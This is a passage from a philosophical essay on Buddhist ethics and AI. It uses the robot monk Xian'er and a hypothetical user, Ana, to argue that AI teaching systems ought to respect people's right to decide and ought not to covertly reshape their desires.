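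A system that teaches on request fits the discourse to the Kālāmas best. Travagnin (2026), in *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?*, asks whether Buddhists should treat AI as a skilful means or as a "virtuous friend" who helps people along the path. Her example is Xian'er, a robot monk in China. A temple developed it as a skilful means of attracting visitors, but some young practitioners now talk and practise with it as they might with a virtuous friend. The two roles carry different risks because a skilful means can involve concealment, as when the father in the burning house hides his plan until his children are safe, whereas people can ask a friend about his intentions.

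Waiting for a request isn't enough, because the system could prompt Ana to ask or choose which practices she hears about. Her gratitude afterwards wouldn't prove that the system had been right, since Śāriputra was grateful and so are people whom a cult has converted. Before she starts, a teaching system should tell her what it aims to change in her. It should also refer her to other teachers who might disagree with it, and let her stop as easily as a monk can leave the order. The soldier, the prisoner and the employee may need more protection, because they can't easily refuse a course that their superiors recommend.

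### The right to decide

If Buddhists are right about craving, Ana is often a poor judge of her own good. The welfare claim then fails, and so does the part of the authority claim that assumes she judges well. But her right to decide doesn't depend on judging well. One reason to respect that right is that no one else is a safer judge, though this reason would weaken if a reliable judge appeared.

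Buddhism supplies another reason not to override people's desires. If the good it offers is insight, nobody can gain it on another person's behalf, and forcing someone to sit in a meditation hall wouldn't make them understand anything. This argument depends on how closely ending craving is tied to understanding it. A drug or an implant might one day end craving directly, and a Buddhist who cared only about suffering would then have little reason to wait for a person's consent.

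The remaining reason not to change people's desires is closer to Berlin's. Ana can consider an argument, answer it and change her mind, and someone who secretly alters her desires treats her as if she couldn't. This objection doesn't require an enduring self, because on Cummiskey's account of agency, people without one can still respond to reasons. It also explains why the father may trick small children out of a fire, and why a friend may hold on to a smoker's cigarettes until Friday, as she asked, because the children and the smoker can soon look back and object. If an AI system permanently removed Ana's ambition, she would also lose the point of view from which she might have objected.

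Ana's right to run her own life doesn't give anyone else a right to shape her cravings. If a government stops a betting company from working out the hour when each customer is least able to resist betting, every customer is still free to bet.
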